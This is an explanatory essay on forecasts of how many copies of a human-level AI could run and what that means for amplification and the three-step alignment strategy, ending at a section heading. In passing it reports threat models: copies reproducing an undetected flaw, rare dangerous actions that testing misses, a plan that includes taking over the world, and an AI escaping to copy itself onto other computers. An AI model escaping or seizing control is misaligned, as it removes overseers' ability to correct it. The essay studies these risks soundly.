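# How many copies of a human-level AI could be run, and what their number means for amplification

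## Copying an AI, and why the number of copies matters

Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run many copies of it at the same time. A human-level AI is one that can do the intellectual work of a human professional working at a computer. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "transformative AI" to mean nearly the same thing. Copies of such an AI would amount to a workforce whose size depends on chips and electricity. Some proposals for making advanced AI safe start with one AI that people have good reason to trust, then use many copies of it for work that no single copy or human could do alone. This general idea is called amplification. Its prospects depend partly on how many copies could run and partly on whether they would stay as trustworthy as the first.

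### What a copy consists of

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. During training, the network processes a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The result is a long list of numbers in a file. A developer can send that file to another data centre like any other file, and some developers publish theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from closed-weight models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's interface.

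Running a trained model is called inference. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. At each step, it computes one more token from the text so far and adds it to the end. That text, called the context, includes the instructions, the conversation, any documents and the model's own earlier output. In an ordinary session, inference does not change the model's weights.

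A copy, or instance, is one running session of a trained model with its own context. Copies don't each need a separate set of weights, because a group of chips holding one set can serve many sessions at once. Two copies with the same weights and the same context will behave alike, apart from some randomness in the choice of tokens. If their contexts differ, their outputs soon look very different. One may be preparing a tax return while the other works on a proof, and neither has access to the other's work unless someone passes it on.

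AI agents, which are models set up to pursue a goal over many steps, often have memory among their tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This lets a copy save information in one session and read it in a later one. After some weeks, copies that began identical may have saved quite different information and may behave differently as a result.

### Train once, deploy many

Developing a leading AI model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pre-training alone, the stage that gives a model its broad base of information, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

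Training a frontier model commonly takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one instance takes a few dozen, according to Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Train once, deploy many*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that the training chips could run between several hundred and a few thousand instances. Here, a copy means a separate session, so the number of copies would be larger still, since each group of chips can serve many sessions.

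The gap is so wide because training involves an enormous amount of text. Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer; FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Producing one token takes roughly two FLOP for every weight in the model. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post about the likely size of the first population of human-level AIs, gives figures for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, of about 10¹² FLOP to produce a token and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the whole of training. By these figures, training used as much computation as writing 20 trillion tokens, which would take a single copy more than 60,000 years at ten tokens a second.

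Once an AI has been trained, the owner of the chips used for training can use them to run copies of it. Most estimates of the number of copies start from this observation. The estimates collected in *Counting AGIs* range from a hundred thousand to three trillion.

One training run serves every copy of an AI, whereas people have to be trained individually. Each new surgeon, for example, has to go through medical school. According to Epoch AI, this is why a company can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person.

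Erdil and Besiroglu also draw a stronger conclusion, that doubling the computing power available to AI can more than double what it produces. Let T be the computation spent on training a model and I the computation spent on running it, and let f(T, I) be the resulting output. They assume that, for a given model, output is proportional to I, on the grounds that twice as many copies do twice as much work. They also assume that developers can trade one kind of computation for the other, so that

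f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·xᶜ).

A developer who cuts training computation by a factor of x can keep output the same by using xᶜ times as much computation to run the model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try a problem several times. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Setting x equal to T and applying the first assumption shows that output is proportional to I·Tᶜ. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of computation quadruples output, because there is twice as much computation for running copies and each unit of it yields twice as much.

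Epoch AI states most of the argument's limits. The trade between training and running usually works only over a few factors of ten, and the calculation ignores the fall in prices that extra output would cause. The assumption that matters most for safety proposals is that doubling the number of copies doubles the work done. This is roughly true of answering customer enquiries, because each enquiry stands alone. It is less likely to hold for research, because one result often has to wait for another, and two copies may spend a week finding the same thing. Erdil and Besiroglu list output that grows in proportion to the number of AI workers among the unrealistic assumptions of their simple model of an AI economy.

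### What depends on the number

*Counting AGIs* describes two extremes. If a human-level AI takes so much computation that only a few copies can run, the world just after its invention would look much as it did before. If it takes little computation, there could be hundreds of millions of copies. The post notes that a hundred million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. Because a copy may work much faster or slower than a person, such comparisons are clearer in human-equivalents. One human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches the work of one human professional, however many copies produce it.

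The number of copies could also keep rising. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* presents this as the core of the argument that AI could cause explosive economic growth, since the stock of AI chips can double in a year and the human population can't. The argument requires AI that can fully replace human workers. If an AI does only nine tenths of a job, people still have to do the rest, and the number of people can't grow as quickly as the number of chips.

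The copies could do AI research, among other jobs. *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI. A similar number of human-level AI researchers should therefore speed up that progress considerably, and the better systems they produced would speed it up further. If there were only a few dozen copies, the rate of progress would still depend mostly on human researchers.

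The number of copies matters in a different way if progress stalls. *Counting AGIs* describes an "AI coldsnap", a period in which AI stays at about human level, perhaps because a government halts development or a war cuts off the supply of chips. The copies could not then make up for small numbers by becoming more capable, so the effect of human-level AI on society would depend heavily on how many copies the existing chips could run.

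### The three-step strategy

In AI safety, the number of copies matters for one plan for alignment. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Present methods rely largely on people judging whether an AI's output is good, so they become harder to apply as the output goes beyond what people can check.

The forum post *How large of an army could you make with the first ‘human-level’ AGIs?* describes a popular strategy for getting round this difficulty. Developers first build a human-level AI by extending current methods: imitation of human work, feedback from people, adversarial training (deliberately provoking bad behaviour, then training against it) and tools for inspecting the inside of the network. They then copy it "loads of times" and set the copies to work on solving alignment, or on "whatever needs to be done", which the post says includes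 taking over the world.

The plan is attractive because humans need to align only a system about as capable as themselves, whose work they have some hope of checking. The copies then take on the harder problem of aligning systems more capable than any human. The plan therefore depends on getting the first step right. If developers miss a flaw in the original AI, the second step reproduces it in every copy, and the third makes those copies responsible for the research meant to make later systems safe.

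The post mostly sets that danger aside and considers whether the copies would be competent enough. It grew out of conversations about whether such a collective could carry out a "pivotal act", a term in AI safety for an intervention large enough to remove the danger from later AI systems. Its answer depends on how many copies could run and how fast. For comparison, the post assumes that about 200,000 researchers and engineers work on AI and only about 100 work on its safety. A few thousand competent copies would far outnumber the people working on safety. The post concludes that an aligned human-level AI would "probably be ‘enough.’"

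An important caveat in the post is that the first human-level AI might be a large group of small models trained to delegate to one another, rather than a single compact model, because this might be the cheapest way to reach human level. Such a system would need a lot of computation to do the work of one human, so developers might have an AI they could experiment with well before they could afford to run many copies.

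### A tree of assistants and a workforce

Amplification means combining many calls to a trusted AI, often under a human's direction, into a system more capable than a single call. In the technical literature, the word usually refers to a specific procedure. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines it as a human answering a question with access to a model. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the human can call on several copies of the model. The human breaks the question into subquestions, a copy answers each one, and the human decides how to combine the answers.

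If the copies can consult further copies in the same way, the result is a tree. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a hundred-page design document and the question of what the largest risks would be in carrying the design out. A coordinator who has not read the document could ask one copy about each chapter. Each of those copies could put narrower questions to others, until the questions concerned single facts on single pages. The answers then pass back up the tree. If every question splits into five and the splitting goes on for six levels, the bottom level alone has 15,625 copies. (Developers who train a model this way do not have to run the whole tree, since they work on one level at a time.)

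The three-step strategy instead uses copies as a workforce, like the staff of a research institute. A copy might spend months on one project, keep notes, run experiments, read what other copies have written and decide what to try next. The copies aren't all working on parts of a single question, and no one person combines all their results.

The tree and the workforce both use many copies of one trusted AI, and discussions of amplification sometimes treat them as the same. The tree works only if people, or models imitating them, can break hard problems into parts that separate copies can handle, each seeing little beyond its own part. Every copy stays close to its original condition because it starts with a fresh context, answers one question and stops. A workforce can take on problems that nobody knows how to divide in advance, because its copies run for a long time and build up experience.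 That experience also makes them differ from the system that the developers tested.

### Too few, or too many

There are two opposite worries about the number of copies. The first is that the copies could not do enough work. A human-level AI may need so much computation that few copies can run. *How large of an army could you make with the first ‘human-level’ AGIs?* gives an 80% confidence interval for the amount of work the copies could do, and the top of that interval is a thousand to a million times the bottom, depending on the year in which the AI arrives. Even a large number of copies might be worth less than it appears, because copies with the same weights are liable to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If a thousand copies check a proof, they may all miss an error for the same reason, whereas each of a thousand human reviewers has some chance of catching an error that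 the others missed.

The opposite worry is that there would be too many copies, and that they would grow too different. Developers trust the original because they have tested it, but tests cover only a limited time and range of situations. A million copies working for a year would meet situations that no tester thought of. If an AI does something dangerous once in every million tasks, a test of ten thousand tasks will very probably miss it, but copies that together complete a million tasks a day will do it about once a day. Each copy's notes, and any further training on its own work, also make it less like the system that passed the tests.

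Both worries can be justified at once. Copies can differ a lot in what they know and what they are trying to do, yet share a blind spot that comes from their common weights. Measures against one worry can make the other worse. Copies that specialise and keep what they learn make a more varied and useful workforce, but the original tests are less informative about each of them. Resetting every copy to its starting state each evening would keep those tests relevant, but the copies would start each day with no memory of the previous day's research.

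## Estimates from the computer that trained the AI

The best-known estimates date from 2022 to 2024. Human-level AI did not exist then, so forecasters could not know how large it would be or what chips it would run on. But they could be fairly sure that its developer would have enough chips to train it, so most of them started from those chips, known as the training cluster.

### The training-cluster formula

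Suppose that training takes C FLOP and lasts T seconds. The cluster's average speed is then C/T FLOP/s, and it can presumably keep that speed up when its owner switches it to running copies. If each copy needs r FLOP/s, then

number of copies = C / (T × r).

For a language model, this simplifies. Let P be the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. Producing a token takes about 2P FLOP, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Learning from a token costs about three times as much, for a reason that Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives in a footnote. The network first processes the token in the ordinary way (a forward pass). The training algorithm then works back through the layers to find out how each weight should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Training therefore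 takes about 6PD FLOP, and the cluster can produce

(6PD / T) / 2P = 3D / T tokens per second.

The model's size cancels out. A model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as much computation to run, but its developer also needed ten times as much computing power to train it on the same text in the same time. During training, the cluster processed D tokens in T seconds. It can produce tokens three times as fast, because producing a token takes a third of the computation of training on one.

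Modern language models are trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI. If an AI is trained on a similar amount, 13 trillion tokens, over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the cluster can produce (3 × 1.3 × 10¹³) / (8.64 × 10⁶) tokens per second, which is about 4.5 million. At ten tokens per second for each copy, it can run about 450,000 copies.

A longer training run lowers the number, because the developer can do the same training with fewer chips. If the run in the example had lasted a year, the cluster would support about 124,000 copies. *Counting AGIs* assumes a 100-day run. GPT-3 trained for 35 days and GPT-4 for 95. No frontier model had trained for more than 180 days when the post appeared, because chips and methods go out of date during a long run. An error in T is therefore unlikely to change the result by more than a factor of two or three.

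The rate of ten tokens per second is much less certain. It is a convention for how much text a copy must produce to keep up with one person, and doubling it would halve the number of copies. The formula also assumes that the chips are as efficient at producing text as they were at training, but memory speed often makes them less efficient at producing text.

### Why larger training runs support more copies

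Developers train larger models on more text. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the research funder Open Philanthropy, uses a rule from DeepMind's work on a language model called Chinchilla. Under this rule, a developer with a fixed amount of training computation gets the best model by using about 20 tokens of text for every weight. With D equal to 20P, training takes 120P² FLOP and the cluster yields 60P/T tokens per second. A model ten times as large then needs a hundred times as much training computation. If training takes the same time, the cluster that trains the larger model can produce ten times as many tokens per second from it.

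So the more expensive an AI is to train in this way, the more copies its developer can run. For a year-long training run, Finnveden estimates that the developer could generate 200 million tokens per second with a model that has 10¹⁴ weights, and 2 billion with one that has 10¹⁵. The number could be far higher if human-level AI has to learn from long tasks. If an AI had to work for an hour before anyone could tell whether it had done well, each item of training data would require an hour of thinking. With items of that length and three months of training, the estimate for a model with 10¹⁴ weights is about a trillion tokens per second.

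People learn to read and reason from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. If researchers found a way to train AI on as little text, D would fall, and the training cluster would support far fewer copies. Finnveden says his conclusion holds as long as models don't become much more efficient at learning from data.

Developers can also change the number of copies by departing from the 20-to-1 rule. They often train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, because it then takes less computation to run. For a fixed amount of training computation, halving the number of weights doubles both the amount of training text and the number of tokens per second that the cluster can produce. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists this among the ways to reduce the computation needed to run a model, but the saving is limited to about a factor of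 five.

Finnveden then looks for a number below which the population could not fall. He puts the world's stock of AI chips at the time at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and assumes that a quarter of it, 10²¹ FLOP/s, would run human-level AI if such AI existed. Suppose first that training the AI took all of that quarter for a year. Allowing for chips that work at half their theoretical speed, the Chinchilla rule gives a model with 1.1 × 10¹³ weights, and the same chips can produce about 23 million tokens per second from it. (The last line of the calculation prints 1.6 × 10¹³ weights, but only the smaller figure gives 23 million.)

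If human-level AI needed a bigger training run than that, the training cluster could produce more than 23 million tokens per second. If it needed a smaller one, the model would be smaller and need less compute to run, so a quarter of the world's chips could again produce more than 23 million. Either way, 23 million is the minimum, which is enough for roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. Finnveden cautions that a quarter of the world's chips is probably too high a share, and that many of them have too little memory for so large a model. On the other hand, older or simpler chips that can't be used for training can often run a finished model.

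Finnveden concludes from this that quantity will come before quality. AI systems would produce many more tokens per second than there are AI researchers, so they could contribute more to AI research than people do while each token is still worth less than a second of a researcher's thought.

### Two forecasts based on the brain

Forecasters who published in 2022 had less evidence, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had not yet appeared. Two of them took their figures from Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which uses the human brain to estimate how much computing a transformative AI would need.

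Holden Karnofsky made such an estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed an AI that arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or a little over 300 million years. The computation used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year, which Karnofsky compared to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He regarded this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money that their owner could use to rent more chips.

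This calculation gives a total amount of work, regardless of how long training took. The number of copies running at once depends on how quickly the owner wants the work done. On Karnofsky's figures, a cluster that trained the AI in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion copies at once, and in another 100 days they would do the same 300 million years of work.

Both inputs favored a high number of copies. Karnofsky notes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about a tenth of the report's central estimate for running the AI, and that 10³⁰ FLOP is about ten times its central estimate of what a developer could afford in 2036. He adds that the report's central assumptions together would give even more copies, because they put the AI's arrival later and make its training run larger.

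*How large of an army could you make*, the forum post about the three-step strategy, uses the same report but assumes an AI that takes much more computation to run. It measures the copies' output in years of human work per day, using the formula X/(YZ). X is the computation used for training, Y is the computation a copy needs for one year of work, and Z is the length of training in days, which the post assumes is 60. To calculate Y, the post assumes that a copy needs 10¹⁷ FLOP for each subjective second, the amount of thinking a person does in one second.

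The post misstates the compute needed for a subjective year as 3.17 × 10⁹ FLOP, which is less than the 10¹⁷ FLOP it gives for a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the correct figure is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing 10¹⁷ by the number of seconds in a year, instead of multiplying, produces the post's figure. A footnote gives the correct formula, and the error does not seem to have affected the results, which would otherwise have been about 10¹⁵ times too large.

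For 2050, the post estimates about a million copies, each thinking at 100 times human speed. That is equal to 100 million people, or about 270,000 years of work per day. The post assumes that 200,000 people worked on AI at the time, who together did about 550 years of work per day. These figures imply that the training run took about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 50 times as much as Karnofsky's. The forecast still yields fewer human-equivalents than his because the post assumes that each needs a thousand times as much computation to run.

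The token formula can be used to check both forecasts. Under the Chinchilla rule, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 9 × 10¹³ weights. Producing ten tokens per second with that model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the same compute would run about 17 million copies for a year, compared with Karnofsky's several hundred million. For the 2050 forecast, the same calculation gives about 760 million human-equivalents, compared with the post's 100 million.

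### Forecasts based on GPT-4

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run on the cluster that trained it, and *Counting AGIs* sets out his reasoning. He assumed the training run used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which implies a cluster running at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, so Davidson inferred about 5 × 10¹¹ weights from the Chinchilla rule. Each token would then take 10¹² FLOP, so the cluster could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each.

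Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many weights as GPT-4 and ten times as much training text, and that both would grow tenfold again for GPT-6. By Finnveden's reasoning, the number of copies also grows tenfold with each generation, so Davidson estimated 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. He made these forecasts in 2023, before OpenAI had trained either model, and described the growth in weights and text as a simple assumption.

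He reached a far larger number in a separate report on how fast AI might advance, where he considered an AI that takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run. If its developers used another 10³⁶ FLOP to run it over a year, about 3 trillion copies could work on AI software. Its training run would be tens of billions of times larger than GPT-4's.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that predicted AGI by 2027. He thought that developers would be able to run many millions of copies and perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon at more than ten times human speed. His main assumption was that a token from the best available model would go on costing about the same, even as the models improved. OpenAI's customers were paying less to use GPT-4 than they had paid for GPT-3 when it came out. (He also credited a person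 with only 100 tokens per minute of inner speech, so the same output counts as about six times as many people as under Davidson's rule.)

Aschenbrenner also gave an argument for the constant cost. He measured progress in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as additional computation. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in effective compute should make a model ten times as large and ten times as expensive to run. But he attributed about half of the growth, counted in factors of ten, to better algorithms. If those algorithms also made running a model ten times cheaper, the two effects would cancel. The price evidence is weaker than this argument suggests, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or a company accepts a lower margin.

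*Counting AGIs* also points out that a more compute-efficient training algorithm brings human-level AI forward, to a time when the developer has a smaller cluster. Only efficiency gains in running the model, beyond those in training it, increase the number of copies that the training cluster can support. One such gain comes from storing the weights less precisely after training.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the least detailed estimate. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, he wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He said the number of copies matched the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. His supporting footnote covers only speed. In it, he wrote that models at the time could read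 a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, and that faster chips had so far made up for the slowness of larger models. Together, his figures amount to tens to hundreds of millions of human-equivalents.

### The four methods of *Counting AGIs*

*Counting AGIs* also makes its own estimates, extending Epoch AI's projection of the largest training run possible each year. In that projection, the largest run grows from 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 to 3.9 × 10²⁷ in 2027 and 1.9 × 10²⁹ in 2030, when the supply of electricity starts to limit it. The post then estimates the compute needed to run one human-equivalent in four ways. The table gives the results for AI that arrives in 2030. For methods that use tokens, the figures use the strictest of the post's conversion rates, about 13 tokens per second for each person.

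| Method | How it sets the cost of running the AI | Human-equivalents in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A token costs the same fraction of the training run as it did for GPT-3 | About 7,800 |
| Flat cost | A token costs the same as it did for GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |
| Brain | One person's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 22 million |
| Chips | A chip produces a hundredth as many tokens per second as it does with GPT-4 | 20 million |

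The fixed-ratio method starts from GPT-3, whose training took about 900 billion times as much computation as producing one token. The post assumes the same ratio for future models, so it gets the same population however large the training run is. The post calls this result curious, but it follows from the token formula, because training computation divided by the computation needed to produce one token is 6PD/2P, or 3D. Fixing the ratio at 900 billion therefore means assuming that developers will keep training their models on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and nobody expects them to. With GPT-4's ratio instead of GPT-3's, the method gives a population of between 52,000 and 518,000, depending on how much of GPT-4 is active when it produces a token. The post calls this method the least justifiable of the four.

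The flat-cost method starts from how much people used ChatGPT. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated 13 million daily users, 15 queries each and 2,000 tokens per answer. The post doubles the result to allow for growth, which gives 9 million tokens per second, equal to about 675,000 people. It then scales this number in proportion to the size of the training run, which gives 125 million human-equivalents by 2027 and 6.1 billion by 2030.

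The starting figure may be too high. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens per day. That is 1.2 million per second, about an eighth of the post's figure, although growth in the use of ChatGPT may explain part of the difference. Dividing the 2030 estimate by eight would still leave more than 700 million human-equivalents.

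For the brain method, the post uses a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, who judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Dividing the computing power of each year's training cluster by this number gives 28,000 human-equivalents in 2025, 449,000 in 2027 and 22 million in 2030.

The chip method counts hardware directly. Epoch AI projected that in 2030 a leading developer might have the equivalent of 102 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used when the projection was made. One H100 could produce about 256 tokens per second with GPT-4. Training runs in 2030 would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, so under the Chinchilla rule the model would have 100 times as many weights. Each chip would then produce only 2.56 tokens per second, for a total of 261 million tokens per second. Better memory might raise the AI population from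 20 million to 65 million.

The token formula gives an estimate within a factor of two of the chip method's, without using the number or speed of the chips. If GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, a cluster that trained a model on 100 times as much text could produce 450 million tokens per second. Both methods rely on the Chinchilla rule, so both would be wrong if developers stopped following it.

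The post also averages the estimates from all four methods across all the years it considers. The mean is 2.8 billion, but it falls to 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest figures. The post then multiplies both by 24, because AI doesn't sleep, several developers might build it, and chips used for training could switch to running copies. These averages aren't very useful, because they mix estimates of populations in different years, such as 2025 and 2035. The post itself suggests looking at the figures for a single year.

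### Where the spread comes from

Much of the disagreement is about how the compute needed to run a model changes as training runs grow. With a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, the number of copies would stay the same if developers used no more text than before, grow 100-fold under the Chinchilla rule, and grow 10,000-fold if the compute needed to generate each token stayed constant. Forecasters who agree about GPT-4, chips and electricity can therefore still give very different estimates for 2030.

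The other large source of disagreement is how much computing power it takes to match one person. Davidson's rule of ten tokens per second puts a copy of GPT-4 at 10¹³ FLOP/s, although nobody claims GPT-4 could do all of a professional's work. Karnofsky used 10¹⁴ for human-level AI, Carlsmith's estimate is 10¹⁵, and the post about the army of copies uses 10¹⁷. Karnofsky's training run of 10³⁰ FLOP is enough computation to run 300 million copies for a year at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, or 300,000 at 10¹⁷.

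*How large of an army could you make* is the only one of these forecasts to say how uncertain each of its inputs is. It gives standard deviations in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten: 1 for the training computation, 2 for the cost of a subjective second and 0.5 for the length of training. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, and the standard deviation of the result is

√(1² + 2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.3 orders of magnitude.

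Uncertainty about the computation needed per subjective second accounts for 76% of the variance (4 of 5.25). Training computation accounts for 19% and training time for 5%. An 80% interval extends about three orders of magnitude on either side of the central estimate. For 2050, it runs from 100,000 to 100 billion human-equivalents.

Knowing exactly how much computation a subjective second takes would shrink the interval to a factor of about 27 on either side, while knowing the exact size of the training run would leave it at a factor of more than 400. The true range over all possible arrival dates may be narrower than the calculated one, because an AI that takes more computation to run would probably also take more to train, so it would arrive later, when developers have more chips.

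This is consistent with the token formula, in which the compute needed to run the model cancels out, because the formula counts only tokens. Converting tokens into people still requires an assumption about how many tokens match a person's work. The rates in *Counting AGIs* range from 1.2 to 13 tokens per second, and all of them rest on the assumption that a token from the AI is worth as much as a token of human thought. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* argues that the counts by Karnofsky, Davidson and Finnveden could be far too high if the first human-level systems need a lot of extra reasoning for each task.

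### One cluster or the world's computing

In a comment on *Counting AGIs*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different objection. He argued that for most purposes the estimate should use all the world's chips, since human-level AI would not stay on one developer's cluster for long. Someone might steal the weights or publish them. The AI might escape and copy itself to other computers, or competitors might build their own version within months. Even if none of this happened, a company whose AI could do any remote job could earn enough to rent chips wherever they were available. Byrnes would divide the world's computing power, including home computers, by 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Finnveden's figure for the world's AI chips in 2023 gives 40 million copies, not counting home computers.

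*Counting AGIs* gave two reasons for counting only the developer's own chips: rival companies would be competing for the rest, and a government that built human-level AI would probably keep it on secure machines. Byrnes rejected the first reason because two companies with human-level AI would outbid every ordinary customer for a cloud provider's chips, so the chips would run human-level AI whichever company won. He accepted that a government might keep its AI contained, but expected this to last only a few months. He argued that the number of copies during those months would make little difference unless somebody used the time to make the world safe from later AI systems.

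The authors replied that the period might be longer than Byrnes expected, citing their post's reasons for a long pause at human level, such as a technical plateau or a war that stops chip production. Byrnes answered that most of these would hinder the development of better AI but would not prevent anyone from running the existing AI on existing chips. The authors granted part of this, but thought that a government might halt work at every leading company at once, and that an AI only just at human level is less likely to escape than a far more capable one. They also expected only a few companies to be near the frontier, so including rivals would multiply the population by perhaps two or three. They agreed that a developer would be able to rent more chips over time, but said that long contracts would tie up some of the supply and that it was unclear how fast the rest would become available.

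Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing from cloud providers. This makes it hard to maintain the claim in *Counting AGIs* that a developer would have trouble using chips it had not built up itself. But Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* (2026) found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta develop frontier AI themselves, and might prefer to keep their chips rather than rent them to a competitor that had just overtaken them.

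Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A summary of the same article in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a combined share of 20–30% for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025.

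On these figures, all the AI chips in the world could run seven to ten times as many copies as the chips OpenAI uses. The factor is larger if we count only the chips OpenAI uses for training. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that a developer should use about as much computation to run its models as to train them. For example, a company that used 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for running could, in principle, get the same performance by using 10 for each, which would cut the total from 101 to 20. If OpenAI splits its chips evenly, the world has 13 to 20 times as many as it uses for training.

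A factor of 20 is large, but it is smaller than one standard deviation in the computing needed for a subjective second, which is a factor of 100. It should also shrink, because Epoch AI expects that the leading laboratories may hold a much larger share of the world's computing within a few years, which would make one developer's chips a better guide to the total.

For amplification and the three-step strategy, the developer's own chips are a better basis for an estimate than all the world's chips. Both proposals need copies of an AI that its developer has reason to trust, working on tasks the developer chooses. If the rest of the world's chips also run human-level AI, many of the copies on them will belong to competitors or come from stolen weights. Byrnes's larger number then includes systems that the trusted copies would have to protect people against.

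## How much computing one human-level worker needs

How much work a cluster does depends on how many tokens the model uses for a job and whether the finished job is acceptable, so a cluster that can run 450,000 sessions of a model doesn't necessarily do the work of 450,000 people. One session may find a bug in twenty minutes while another, on the same kind of chip, works for a day without success. The forecasts based on training clusters mostly assumed a fixed rate, such as ten tokens per second for each person. Since 2025, forecasters have also been able to look at how many tokens capable models use on tasks that people are paid to do.

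### Tokens in a working day

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5, then its leading model, on tasks GPT-5 could already do. Epoch divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated the daily output in two ways. One started from press reports, which suggested that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44% of it, or about 480,000 chips, to run models. Chips running a model reach only a fraction of their top speed, which Epoch AI assumed to be 5–30%, so about 10²⁵ FLOP per day are left. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, a range based on a guess at GPT-5's size, that is enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

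The other calculation starts from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Software that other companies build on OpenAI's models might add a quarter of that, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two calculations gives a median of 19 trillion tokens per day. For comparison, Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in a month, a little over 30 trillion per day, although that figure may include text that the models only read.

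Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words per minute. Over eight hours, that is roughly 240,000 tokens, or 8.4 per second, close to Davidson's estimate of ten. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

That figure is right only if GPT-5 gets as much done per token as a person does, which isn't the case on software tasks. In tests by METR, a research organisation, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of such work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens. The table shows how much this changes the count. Its last column gives each worker's share of the daily 10²⁵ FLOP, spread over an eight-hour day.

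| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per workday | Workers | Computing per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million | 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s |
| Software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million | 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Combined median | 2.7 million (implied) | 7 million | 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |

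The 7 million is Epoch AI's median from combining the two approaches, and the 90% interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million. The article's abstract gives "tens of millions", which is within the interval but several times the figure in the text. The interval is wide partly because the right number of tokens varies by task. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person would use in thinking, so a rate based on debugging would underestimate how many human translators it could match.

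*Counting AGIs* calls this exchange rate "capabilities per token" and offers it as an adjustment to the post's other methods. If a person's token counts as 1, a GPT-5 token on METR's tasks counts as between 0.03 and 0.3. Multiplying 80 million by those values gives the 2.4 to 24 million in the table. The post's formula divides by capabilities per token, but its own example requires multiplying. Division would turn 80 million workers into about 270 million to 2.7 billion, so the AI's workforce would grow as its tokens became less useful. The authors correctly called capabilities per token a "multiplier" in a reply to a reader.

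### The same hardware counted in brains

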